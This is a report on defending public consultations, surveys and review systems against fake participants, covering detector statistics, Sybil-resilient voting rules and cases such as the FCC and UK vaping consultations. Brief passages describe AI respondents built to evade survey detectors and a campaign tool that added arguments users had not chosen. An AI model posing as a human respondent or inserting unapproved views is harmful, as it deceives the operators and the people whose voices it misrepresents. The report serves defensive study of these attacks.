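Edwards and colleagues give an example from medicine. In a rapid HIV test, 5.3 percent of 225 pregnant women tested positive, and the correction reduced the estimated infection rate to 2.4 percent. But the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 women known to be uninfected, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 points, so it was compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to more than 9 percent.

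The survey company Prolific tested its detector on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by humans, and it made no mistakes, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. With only 124 human surveys tested, the true rate of false flags could still be as high as about 2.4 percent. The detector then flagged fewer than 1 percent of some 4,800 responses from 12 companies, which false flags alone could explain. It flagged about 16 percent of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which is too many for false flags alone. Prolific funded the study, and Westwood, who built the evasive AI respondent, objected that outsiders could not test the detector.

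A weak detector makes the correction unreliable. Researchers apply the same formula when they use one AI model to grade another's answers, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. With 60 percent sensitivity and 50 percent specificity, for example, the formula divides by 0.1, so a one-point error in the flagged share becomes a ten-point error in the estimate.

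### When attackers adapt

A detector's error rates go out of date. Suppose the attackers in the first example learn to evade the detector and its sensitivity falls from 90 to 45 percent. There are still 909 fakes, but the detector flags 409 of them, plus the same 182 real people. An operator who uses the old rates will calculate that 4.4 percent of responses are fake and may wrongly report that the share of fakes has halved.

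Specificity can drift too. If more honest people start writing with AI and the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of honest participants instead of 2, the same operator will calculate that 12 percent of participants are fake and report an increase, even if the true share hasn't changed.

The operator needs to plant new fakes and contact a new sample in every important consultation. If the share of participants flagged as fake changes suddenly, the operator has reason to repeat the tests before announcing anything.

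### Voting rules that tolerate fakes

A binding vote may need a stronger guarantee than an estimate can give. Suppose up to a share s of the ballots may be fake, and the town wants to adopt a proposal only if most real voters support it. In the worst case every fake votes yes. Real voters cast 1 − s of the ballots, and a majority of them is anything above (1 − s)/2. The proposal therefore needs more than

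s + (1 − s)/2 = 1/2 + s/2

of all ballots. If 1,000 of 10,000 ballots may be fake, the threshold is 5,500. When 5,501 ballots say yes and 1,000 of those are fake, 4,501 of the 9,000 real voters still support the proposal. A lower threshold would be unsafe. At 5,400, for instance, 1,000 fakes and 4,401 real voters could pass something that 4,599 real voters opposed.

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, proved this result and examined its drawback. They call a rule safe if fakes cannot force a change that real voters don't want, and live if real voters can still make a change that the fakes oppose. Raising the threshold makes a vote safer but less live, because the fakes can also vote no. If they do, all 5,501 yes votes have to come from the 9,000 real voters, or 61 percent of them.

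| Share of ballots that may be fake | Yes votes needed, of all ballots | Real voters needed if every fake votes no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Over 50 percent | Over 50 percent |
| 5 percent | Over 52.5 percent | Over 55.3 percent |
| 10 percent | Over 55 percent | Over 61.1 percent |
| 20 percent | Over 60 percent | Over 75 percent |
| One third | Over 66.7 percent | More than all of them |

Once a third of the ballots are fake, the attacker can veto any change, even one that every real voter wants. The rule is therefore a poor defense against an attacker who prefers the status quo. Whoever sent the flagged responses to the UK vaping consultation may have been such an attacker.

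The town should set s at a cautious upper limit, because a best guess will often be too low. With an estimate of 9.1 percent and a margin of 2.2 points, s would be about 11.3 percent and the threshold just under 56 percent. Removing the flagged ballots first would leave about 91 fakes among 9,000 and lower the threshold to about 50.5 percent, but it would also discard about 182 real votes.

The same approach works for choosing a number. Suppose a library opens 40 hours a week, and 11 people vote for 36, 38, 40, 42, 44, 46, 48, 50, 52, 80 and 80 hours. The median, or middle vote, is 46. If up to two voters may be fake, the rule drops the two highest votes, as if those were the fake ones, and takes the median of the other nine, which is 44. Shahaf and colleagues proved that the new value is never further from the current one than the real voters' median is. If the recalculated median had been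 40 or less, the library would have kept its current hours.

The alternatives to favoring the status quo are worse, even though favoring it may seem unfair to people who want change. Shahaf and colleagues cite a proof that, without a status quo to fall back on, the only rule that gives nobody a reason to create fake voters follows a unanimous vote and otherwise picks a winner at random.

### When real voters stay home

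These guarantees assume that every real voter takes part. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, drop that assumption. Let σ be the fakes and μ the absent real voters, each as a share of everyone on the electoral roll, including the fakes. If the absent voters could have any opinions at all, a rule can be both safe and live only when

3σ + 2μ < 1

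Even without any fakes, this condition fails once half the eligible voters don't vote. Turnout in online votes is often much lower than 50 percent. Meir and colleagues cite a vote on part of the city budget in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5 percent of about 64,000 eligible people took part.

The condition is strict because the absent voters might all have opposed the proposal. If the people who vote are a random sample of the real voters, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1, which means that fakes must cast fewer than a third of the ballots. People who choose to vote are rarely a random sample, but an operator can draw a random sample instead.

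### Choosing participants by lot

In selection by lot, the operator draws names at random from a list of known people and counts only their answers, so invented respondents have no effect on the count unless they are already on the list.

Suppose a town has 50,000 names on its list, of which 500 are fake, and invites 1,000 people at random. About 10 invitations will go to fakes, whereas all 500 could have responded to an open consultation. The attacker now has to get about 50 fakes onto the list for each one that receives an invitation. The town should close the list before it announces the vote, or attackers will know when adding names is worth the trouble.

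Low response rates weaken this protection. If every fake answers but only 20 percent of the real people do, the town gets 10 fake answers and 198 real ones, and the fake share rises from 1 to almost 5 percent. Reminders and home visits help bring it back down, but replacing people who don't answer with others from the list does not, because the replacements will respond at the same uneven rates.

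A sample of about 200 also has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it cannot show which side has more support when opinion is closely split. Some residents will resent being left out, and an invited person can still sell their answer. The town can keep an open consultation to collect arguments and use only the sample to estimate how many people hold each view.

Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026) reached a similar conclusion about surveys of software developers. They found that five AI models could answer most of the common questions researchers use to screen out non-developers, and they recommend paying respondents only when a survey is limited to known developers.

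### Counting independent evidence

When a consultation asks about a fact, such as whether a street floods, the number of people who say yes matters less than how much independent evidence they have. Twenty residents who each saw the water provide better evidence than twenty who read the same leaflet. When a consultation asks about a preference, such as when the library should close, the twenty leaflet readers still count as twenty opinions.

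*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) defines an epistemic Sybil as a report that adds no information about the question beyond what earlier reports provide. Its sender may be a real person or an AI agent, and may not intend to mislead anyone.

Bara's first theorem shows why an operator can't identify such reports from their content alone. Suppose flooding is as likely as not, and two reports, each right 70 percent of the time, both say that the street floods. If the second is a copy of the first, the chance of flooding is still 70 percent. If the two are independent, it is

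0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5 percent

Two honest witnesses may describe the same flood in the same words, so the reports can be identical in both cases. Any single answer based only on the text will therefore be wrong by at least 7 points in one of the cases. Merging all similar reports will sometimes discard real corroboration, while counting them all will sometimes treat a copy as new evidence.

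Reports that share a source can still add something, since one reader may notice what another missed. In a simple statistical model, m reports are worth

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones, where ρ is the share of each report's random error that comes from the common source. If ρ is 0.3, 100 reports are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and a million would be worth hardly more. The formula is exact only when all the reports are equally accurate and equally related, so for a real consultation it is a rough guide.

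Bara tested these ideas by having a small AI model estimate a fictional company's revenue from short documents. A method that treated every report as independent gave ranges meant to contain the true figure 95 percent of the time. They contained it 94 percent of the time with one report, but only 26 percent of the time with 32 reports on the same document, because the method had become far too confident. This overconfidence disappeared when each of 16 reports came from a different document.

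Another experiment tested software that grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations. Changing only the wording raised the average number of groups by 1.4, while increasing the number of real sources from one to four raised it by only 0.04. The experiment used one model, one artificial task and one grouping method. Other software may do better, but the theorem rules out a method that always works.

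An operator can get better evidence by asking people how they know. A form could ask whether they saw the flood themselves, when they saw it, and whether they have a photograph. Staff can then group the answers by source. People can lie about their sources and use AI to fake photographs, so staff still need to check the evidence that would change the decision.

### What to do with a flagged entry

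An operator can exclude a flagged entry, report it separately or let the participant prove in another way that they are real. Excluding it makes sense when there is strong evidence against that particular entry, such as a denial from the person named as its sender. A detector's score alone is weaker evidence, especially when fakes are rare.

Reporting flagged entries separately suits a purely advisory consultation. In the earlier example, the town could publish support of 60 percent with all responses, 57 percent without the flagged ones and 56 percent after correction. All three figures show a majority, so the town does not need to decide which respondents are real. If the majority depended on the flagged entries, the town would have to verify them or use a sample instead.

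Duplicates need a different approach because many come from real people in organized campaigns. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, suggests welcoming identical comments as a single submission with many signatures, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*. GAO notes that one Labor Department agency may post one example with a tally of similar comments. Neither practice shows that the signatures are real.

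Giving people another way to prove they are real matters most when a decision binds them or gives them something valuable. The health insurance Marketplace asks applicants for documents when their details don't match official records. But some of GAO's invented applicants sent no documents and still got coverage, so an operator has to enforce the request.

Two entries may also claim to be the same person. Credit bureaus sided with whoever had used a Social Security number first, even if that was a thief. The Marketplace allows several enrollments under one number so that the real holder can still get insurance after a theft or a typing error. But this also permits abuse. In 2024, people used nearly 68,000 numbers to obtain more than a year's worth of subsidized coverage. A consultation can avoid both problems by asking both participants for evidence before counting either entry.

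The operator should publish its rule before the first response arrives, because staff who write it later will know which side it helps. The rule should specify what kinds of evidence lead to a flag, what happens after a flag, how long flagged people have to reply and who decides. It can leave out the detector's exact tests, because publishing them would help attackers.

Anyone whose entry the operator excludes should receive a notice and be able to appeal to a person who did not make the first decision. In the first example, about 182 real people might want to appeal, but so might an attacker with 818 flagged fakes. If an appeal takes only a click, the attacker can automate it, much as credit washers file false identity-theft claims. A short phone call or a visit to a staffed desk is harder to automate, and the operator should offer both because some people can't manage one of them. Appeals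 also have to finish before the opinions are used to make a decision.

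## Protecting public consultations and opinion surveys

Attackers on both sides flooded the FCC's 2017 consultation on net neutrality with fake comments. One student submitted 7.7 million of the roughly 9.3 million fakes in favor of keeping the rules, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Another 8.5 million fakes opposed the rules. The two sets nearly cancelled out, but together they far outnumbered the roughly 4 million comments from real people.

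### Who paid for the net neutrality fakes

The campaign against the rules cost $4.2 million and ran through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members include AT&T, Charter and Comcast, as Common Dreams (2021) reported from the New York Attorney General's findings. The industry hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for advertisers, to attract people to their websites with gift cards and sweepstakes and then invite them to join the campaign. Nearly all of these companies made up the responses instead.

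The contractors used real people's details without their consent, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*. The campaign's budget was about 49 cents for each of the 8.5 million fake comments.

Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reported that three lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million. New York fined more contractors in 2023, but Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) criticized the penalty as far too small. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and did not conclude that they had broken New York law.

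A sponsor can benefit from fake comments without facing a penalty, so long as it doesn't look closely at what its contractors deliver. An agency can reduce the incentive to overlook fake comments by requiring campaign organizers to record each person's consent and to produce a random sample of these records on request.

### Generated comments in 2019

The student's software and the lead generators did not need a language model. For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (2019), Weiss wrote a program that used one to generate 1,001 comments about a proposed change to Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes, and submitted them to a federal website. Unlike comments made by swapping words in a template, these had no repeated pattern that a search could find.

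Weiss stopped submitting generated comments once they made up more than half of the 1,810 submitted, then withdrew them. The website had blocked one of the program's internet addresses, but the others kept working, according to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019). Weiss also asked 108 people to sort 26 comments into human and machine-written. They had passed a test of spotting machine-written text, but they were right only 49 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

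The experiment covered one proposal on one website, and the models of 2019 were far weaker than today's. But even then, staff had no reason to think they could find fake commenters by reading carefully. There were also only 809 real comments, so an attacker could submit the majority without sending enough to overload anything.

### The UK consultation on smoking and vaping

In 2023, the UK health department flagged 90,835 responses to its consultation on smoking and youth vaping as coming from bots and excluded them. A short paper by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore in the journal *Tobacco Control* made the episode widely known in October 2026. If the department had counted every response, 81.3 percent of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. Among the 27,921 responses the department kept, 79.6 percent supported restrictions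 and 18 percent opposed them.

The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) briefly explains how the department flagged responses. The flagged responses contained data that did not fit the route a person takes through the online form. For example, a program that sends answers straight to the server might skip a mandatory question. Many flagged responses were also duplicates that arrived in rapid succession from a few internet addresses. The department excluded the flagged responses from its analysis, and a ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

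Maani and Gilmore could not check the flagging. The department refused their first freedom-of-information request because of the cost. It refused a narrower one under exemptions for national security and law enforcement, then released a summary table and a file of the answers without the technical data. The researchers infer from the pattern's scale and direction that it is consistent with earlier tobacco industry campaigns, but they could not identify the sender and name no company.

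Press reports by Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, and by The Guardian went further than the evidence in attributing the responses to artificial intelligence. The paper describes automated responses but does not identify the technology that produced them. The flagged responses were all multiple choice, so a short script could have sent them.

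The attack was also much larger than it needed to be. Supporters of restrictions led by about 62 points among at most 27,921 people, so about 17,200 fake responses against restrictions would have erased their lead. That is about 310 a day over the eight-week consultation. If the fakes had been submitted properly through the form, from different addresses and with a few written answers, the department's checks might have missed them. A spokesperson said the department's controls "worked effectively in this case", which is fair, but it is little evidence of how they would handle a more careful attacker.

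As another safeguard, the consultation required respondents to say whether they had links to the tobacco industry. The department summarized the views of the 307 respondents who disclosed such links but did not consider those views when deciding its policy. This only works on people who answer honestly, but it makes a hidden campaign more embarrassing for a company if somebody exposes it later.

Even after the fakes were removed, the respondents were not a representative sample of the public. Only 2.4 percent of individual respondents said they were 75 or older, compared with 8.7 percent of the population, and 11.4 percent were from Scotland, which has 8.2 percent of the population. The department could reasonably say that most genuine respondents supported restrictions, but not that 79.6 percent of the public did.

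### Comments in real people's names

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of the Los Angeles area, voted on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board usually receives fewer than half a dozen comments on an agenda item. This time it received more than 20,000 messages against the fees through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. The board rejected the fees 7 to 5.

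Staff doubted that the messages were authentic and contacted a small number of the people named. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reported that they tried 172 people. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation.

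Even if the five replies were a random sample, three denials would mean the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The replies probably weren't random either, since one person who receives a puzzling email about a letter they never sent might delete it as spam, while another might be angry enough to answer. To estimate the share to within 10 points, the agency would have needed nearly 100 replies. At the same response rate, it would have had to email about 3,300 people, and phoning 200 would probably have been quicker.

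Other oddities had more than one explanation. Several messages that appeared to be from different people came from a single CiviClick address, but an advocacy company might send real supporters' letters this way. Another message thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had written. That suggests careless automation, but a supporter may or may not have approved the message. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted over half a million people. If so, 20,000 letters would need a response from only 4 percent of them, so a mostly genuine campaign is also plausible.

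Despite the headline, nobody outside the campaign has established how it used AI. It is also unclear whether the messages decided the vote. Agency insiders thought the messages had almost certainly influenced it, and the result would have been reversed if two board members had changed sides. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, almost 40 local governments had objected, and about 250 people had joined the meeting to speak on either side.

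A smaller case in the Bay Area produced firmer evidence. The region's air regulator received at least 85 comments from an AI software company's system opposing a plan to phase out gas water heaters. Entangled Text's *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (2026) reported that the San Francisco Chronicle found ten people named on the comments who said they had not authorized anything. At least ten of the 85 letters, or about 12 percent, therefore lacked the named person's consent. A reporter or an agency can try to reach everyone named on 85 letters.

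In North Carolina, two county commissioners discovered a similar problem when they replied to constituents, who did not know what the commissioners were talking about. An agency can automate this check inexpensively. It could send each person named on a comment a copy with a button that says "I did not send this". People who never open the message will not report anything, so a lack of response doesn't confirm that they sent the comment.

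### Why volume matters although comments are not votes

Agencies generally say that comments are not votes, because an agency has to justify a rule with reasons and evidence. Staff may learn nothing from the tenth email that says a water heater fee is too high, but an email from a plumber who lists the cost of rewiring twenty houses could change the rule. On this view, fake people do harm only if they supply false facts or send so many comments that staff miss the plumber's email.

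Few US proposals receive more than 100,000 comments, and those that do can get a lot of press coverage, according to Marcum and Paine, who both read and answered comments as federal officials. They accept that a total can be a rough measure of support, but warn that it can hide the few comments with useful information. An official who already wants a particular result can also cite a large total without believing it. For example, the New York investigation found that the fake comments provided "cover" for the FCC's repeal.

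Some scholars, including a contributor to the Center for Progressive Reform, think agencies should take mass comments more seriously as expressions of public preference. The contributor sees the millions of comments on recent rules as evidence that people want to take part in government. The argument is strong when a decision depends on values, such as how much cost is acceptable for cleaner air. But even if every comment is genuine, the total measures how many people an organization mobilized, so a random sample is a better guide to what the public prefers.

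The main official guidance in the United States, ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), is meant to help agencies handle large numbers of comments without turning people away. It notes that agencies must consider all relevant submissions and make them public. It recommends single comments with many signatures and software that groups duplicates. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021), the guidance also covers tools such as reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, and the protection of people whose names others have misused.

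Grouping duplicates is still useful against form letters, but it fails when AI words every letter differently. Signatures solve a different problem by letting an honest organization show its support openly, and the agency can then check some of the signatories. By November 2026, ACUS was asking the public for information again.

### People who use AI to take part

An agency can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as fake because they had help from AI. The European Commission's 2026 consultation on tobacco rules is a difficult example. Philip Morris put up posters in tobacco shops with the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice" and a code to scan. The code opened a tool that asked multiple-choice questions and could then write a first-person response for the user to send to the Commission.

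Two Dutch news organizations ran some 65,000 responses from 15 countries through an AI detector. According to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026), about 30 percent of all responses and 71 percent of those from the Netherlands appeared to be AI-written. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) puts the share at 35 percent. Either way, the figure includes people who used an AI tool they chose themselves.

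If a real smoker scanned the code for Philip Morris's tool, answered the questions and chose to send the text, that smoker was one distinct participant who had help from AI, although DutchNews called the tool's responses fake. The stronger objection is that the tool steered what people said. According to the anti-smoking committee, ten of the eleven concerns the tool offered were arguments against stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, the tool also added arguments that a real user had not selected.

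Philip Morris denied steering anyone and called the campaign a legitimate contribution to democracy. One of its executives argued that critics were questioning people's right to be heard (Eunews, 2026). Organizations have always drafted letters for their supporters. The Commission can respect those supporters by counting them, while treating their responses as one campaign with one set of arguments, as it would with printed postcards. In August the Dutch advertising watchdog reprimanded the company, but for breaking the ban on tobacco advertising, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*.

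AI can also increase the number of submissions without any campaign. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets a resident register an objection to housing projects once, then sends it to every project under review. If a council receives fifty objections from this resident, they come from one real opponent, who probably hasn't looked at all fifty plans. The council should count the person once in any total and ask which project the objection is about.

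The largest surge has been in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that passes consumers' complaints to financial companies. The CFPB (2026) reported these totals:

| Year | Complaints received |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Citing the researcher Chris Schmitz, Chen (2026) in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* attributes a fivefold rise in complaints by September 2026 to ordinary people who now had AI help with the forms. That explanation fits the doubling in each of the last two years. But AI cannot explain the whole trend, because complaints also nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

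The bureau itself named several causes, including credit repair companies, language models and AI agents, according to Orrick (2026). Most of the complaints concerned credit reporting. Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026) explains that some people were apparently using the system to raise their credit scores. The bureau warned that questionable complaints were delaying legitimate ones. A real person can file a false complaint written by AI, much as credit washers file false identity-theft claims.

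The totals also count complaints rather than people, and someone with the same error in three credit files has good reason to complain about all three bureaus. To find out how much of the surge came from fake people, the CFPB would have to count distinct complainants and ask a random sample whether they had authorized the complaints in their names.

In June 2026 the CFPB announced changes to its consumer complaint system, including stronger identity checks, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026). It developed the changes with the three credit bureaus and other companies, which know the system well but also benefit if fewer people complain about them. Critics also worry that a cap on complaints from one internet address would hurt people who file from a library or through a credit counselor, according to American Banker's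 *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*.

### Why surveys are easier to distort

Pollsters have to publish numbers, so they can't ignore how many responses they get the way an agency can ignore how many comments it gets. Westwood, who built the evasive AI respondent, estimated that between 10 and 52 AI responses would have been enough to reverse the result in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election.

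Because poll leads are often small, a few dozen fake respondents can reverse them. If 1,500 people answer a poll and one candidate is 2 points ahead, the lead is 30 people. Adding 31 fakes who all choose the other candidate would reverse it. The poll's usual margin of error does not account for fakes, because it covers only random sampling error among real respondents.

Getting 31 fake respondents into a particular poll is harder if the survey company invites its members at random. But many online surveys are open to any member who sees them and meets the criteria, so an attacker with a few dozen accounts could choose which survey to target.

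Survey companies have mostly replied to Westwood with evidence about detection, such as the low rates of fakes that Prolific's detector found outside Mechanical Turk. These rates are good news for most surveys, but they do not refute Westwood, who showed what an attacker could do and did not measure how common attacks were. A low rate can also mean that the detector is missing the best fakes, since Zhang and colleagues' agent went undetected.

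The company that sells the data can be the attacker. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New Hampshire charged eight people connected with two market research firms, Op4G and Slice. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants had paid people to pose as qualified respondents and billed clients about $10 million for the answers. The alleged scheme relied on human labor, so neither a perfect AI detector nor a check that a person was at the keyboard would have stopped it. A client who left all the quality control to the supplier would have been relying on the people accused of the fraud. As with the net neutrality lead generators, the contractors had to fill a quota for a customer who could not see where the responses came from.

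Made-up answers were already common in cheap online surveys before AI. In a 2022 experiment, the Pew Research Center asked people in an opt-in sample, which anybody could join, whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve percent of the adults under 30 said yes, though the true share is close to zero. They probably clicked "yes" to qualify for more paid surveys, but such answers would also inflate the results of a survey about a rare experience or an extreme belief.

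### What recruiting by mail can and cannot solve

The best-protected surveys recruit people by mail. The pollster draws home addresses at random from a postal list, writes to each one, and invites the people who reply to join a panel that answers surveys for months or years. This is called a probability panel because every household on the list has a known chance of selection. An attacker can't join by inventing people, because invitations go only to addresses the pollster picked. To place 31 fakes, the attacker would have to take over the invitations or accounts of 31 chosen households.

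Recruiting panel members by mail does not guarantee that they fill in the surveys themselves. A real member can accept half the reward for letting an AI agent answer, or let a teenager answer on their phone. Selling a place earns little because most panels pay only a few dollars per survey and limit how many each member receives. But a member may still use AI just to save time. Panels also last long enough for some members to transfer their accounts to other people.

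Few people accept a mailed invitation to join a survey panel, and some who join later leave or skip surveys. After all these losses, the final response rate can be around 3 percent. Statistical weighting can correct for differences in age or education if the pollster knows those figures for the whole population, but not for unmeasured differences, such as greater trust in strangers who send letters. A panel with almost no fake members can therefore still produce inaccurate estimates of public opinion.

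Mail recruitment is also slow and expensive, and it reaches few members of small groups. A researcher who needs 300 beekeepers will probably not find that many in a national panel of 10,000 people. A beekeepers' association's membership list is a better starting point than an open advertisement that offers payment to anyone who claims to keep bees.

### A procedure for a consultation

The operator of a public consultation can work through these steps in order. A small consultation with little at stake may need only the first three.

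1. **Decide what the responses are for.** Write down whether staff will use them as evidence, as a measure of opinion or both. If the decision depends on how many people hold a view, arrange a random sample before the consultation opens, and publish the rule for handling suspicious entries.
2. **Build the form to leave evidence.** Record the route and time each respondent takes through it, and set a date for deleting those records. Ask whether an organization supplied the text and whether the respondent has a financial interest. Keep a paper form or a staffed desk for people who can't use the website.
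3. **Give campaigns a separate entrance.** Let organizers submit one text with many signatures, and make them keep proof of each person's consent. This gives honest groups a reason not to disguise a campaign as thousands of individual letters.
4. **Test the checks.** Send in planted fakes, including some by a person who knows how the checks work, and ask real volunteers to respond from a library, a shared house and an old phone.
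5. **Watch responses arrive.** Compare each day's totals by opinion, source and time. If one side jumps overnight, save the technical records at once and look for an ordinary cause, such as a newspaper article.
6. **Contact a random sample.** Include entries that the detector did not flag, and phone or visit if emails get few replies. Then estimate how many participants are fake.
7. **Sort before counting.** Exclude an entry when there is good evidence that no separate person stands behind it, and offer an appeal. Keep AI-assisted people. Put campaign letters together and report how many people signed them.
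8. **Publish enough for others to check.** Give totals with and without the suspicious entries, and let an outside researcher examine the technical records under a confidentiality agreement.

The clearest sign of failure is that someone finds a comment in their name that they did not send. The procedure has also failed if planted fakes reach the final total, if the result changes when staff remove unconfirmed entries, or if nearly everyone in the verification sample ignores the message. A less obvious failure is a drop in responses from older people, renters or library users after a new check begins. If a minister or board member defends the decision by quoting the raw total, the consultation has become a vote, regardless of its rules.

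### A procedure for a survey

1. **Match the sample to the claim.** Use a mail-recruited panel or another list of known people to estimate what a population thinks. An opt-in sample may be good enough for testing whether a question is clear, or for an experiment that compares randomly assigned groups, as long as fakes would not ruin the comparison.
2. **Find out where respondents come from.** Ask the supplier to name its subcontractors, explain how it stops one person from holding several accounts, and give the share of responses it rejects. The contract should let the client recontact respondents and inspect payment and device records.
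3. **Hide what qualifies someone.** Don't advertise a survey for nurses. Ask everyone for their occupation from a long list, so that a person who wants the reward can't tell which answer earns it.
4. **Write new traps for each survey.** Include a claim that almost nobody could truthfully make, like the submarine license, and a few questions whose answers should agree. Keep the traps secret, and don't reject a person for one mistake.
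5. **Attack the survey before an opponent does.** Run AI respondents through a test version, and give at least one builder the full list of traps.
6. **Search for linked respondents.** Look for shared devices and payment accounts, identical patterns of answers, and groups that start within minutes of each other. Allow for families and dormitories.
7. **Recontact some respondents another way.** Phone or write to a random sample and repeat two or three factual questions. A real person should usually give the same year of birth twice.
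8. **Compare the possible fakes with the result.** If 3 percent of the respondents could be fake and one option leads by 2 points, report that the survey can't show which option is ahead.

A survey may have failed if the supplier finds 300 heart surgeons overnight, if rare experiences are suspiciously common, or if an opt-in sample and a mail-recruited one give very different results for young adults. Official figures can also expose problems. If 9 percent of respondents say they receive a benefit that the government pays to 2 percent of the population, the researcher should find out who those respondents are before publishing their answers.

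## Protecting reviews, ratings and account reputation

A good reputation on a shopping site, software platform or forum can benefit an attacker for months, whereas an attacker who distorts a survey has to start again for the next one. Attackers therefore have reason to put more work into building a reputation.

### How sellers buy five-star reviews

Some Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into these groups between October 2019 and June 2020 and identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for reviews. They then followed the products' ratings and sales on Amazon. Because they had found the products through the groups, they did not have to guess from the wording of reviews which sellers were cheating.

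The reviewer buys the product at full price, waits about ten days and posts a detailed five-star review, preferably with photos. The seller then refunds the money through PayPal. About 15 percent of the products also came with a cash commission, which averaged $6.24. Sellers wanted reviewers in the United States whose accounts had a history of reviews.

These reviewers are real, distinct people, so they would all pass a check for fake people. The seller is renting their credentials to get the influence of many satisfied customers.

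Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. A fake review costs the seller about $19 after the refund, fees and tax, and most of that is the cost of the product. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the seller recovers the cost of the review if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If a better-made rival costs $20 to make, it earns $3 per sale, and its seller needs 8.1 extra sales to recover the cost of a fake review. Fake reviews are therefore a better investment for sellers of cheaply made goods.

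In the weeks after recruiting began, the number of new reviews roughly doubled, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. The higher ratings faded within a month, but the products' better search positions lasted much longer. Sellers cut prices and advertised more at the same time, which could explain some of the extra sales.

Amazon unintentionally created a better test in March 2020, when it deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers around then and gained few reviews from it. Those products' sales ranks worsened by about 22 percent, while the ranks of products promoted at other times improved by about 16 percent. This is good evidence that fake reviews increase sales and that deleting them promptly can remove the benefit.

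Ratings fell after sellers' fake-review campaigns ended, and one-star reviews became more common. Among products less than 60 days old when their sellers began recruiting reviewers, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months after the campaign. Many customers had apparently expected better products, which is evidence against some economists' suggestion that fake reviews might work like advertising and help good new products get noticed.

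### Generated reviews and proof of purchase

AI can write the review, but somebody still has to buy the product. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) found that people could tell real reviews from AI-written ones only 50.8 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and too easily fooled by fake negative ones. The AI models tested did no better and tended to classify most reviews as real.

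Software trained to detect fake reviews has sometimes scored higher, but the score may be misleading. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) compared fake reviews written by paid study participants with reviews from Amazon customers. Software could distinguish the participants' truthful reviews from the customers' truthful reviews almost as well. It may therefore have learned to recognize where a review came from, which would not help a site that receives real and fake reviews through the same form.

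Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need trustworthy proof of purchase. Requiring it would stop someone from posting thousands of generated reviews at less than a cent each, but not a seller willing to pay $19. The 2021 study of detection lists three ways around Amazon's purchase label. Companies give customers free products in exchange for praise, send parcels to random addresses registered with Amazon accounts, or take over another product's reviews.

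Among the products that He and colleagues followed, 98 percent of the reviews that Amazon later deleted had the "Verified Purchase" label, compared with 96 percent of those it kept. The label was therefore almost no help to shoppers in deciding which reviews of these products to believe.

### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub is the main website where programmers share code, and they often choose software partly by its number of stars, which are similar to likes. Merchants sell stars, usually in batches of at least 50. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched public activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns that merchants have trouble avoiding.

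- **Low activity:** an account stars one project and does almost nothing else.
- **Lockstep:** at least 50 accounts star the same ten or more projects, with at least 25 of them starring each project within a 30-day period.

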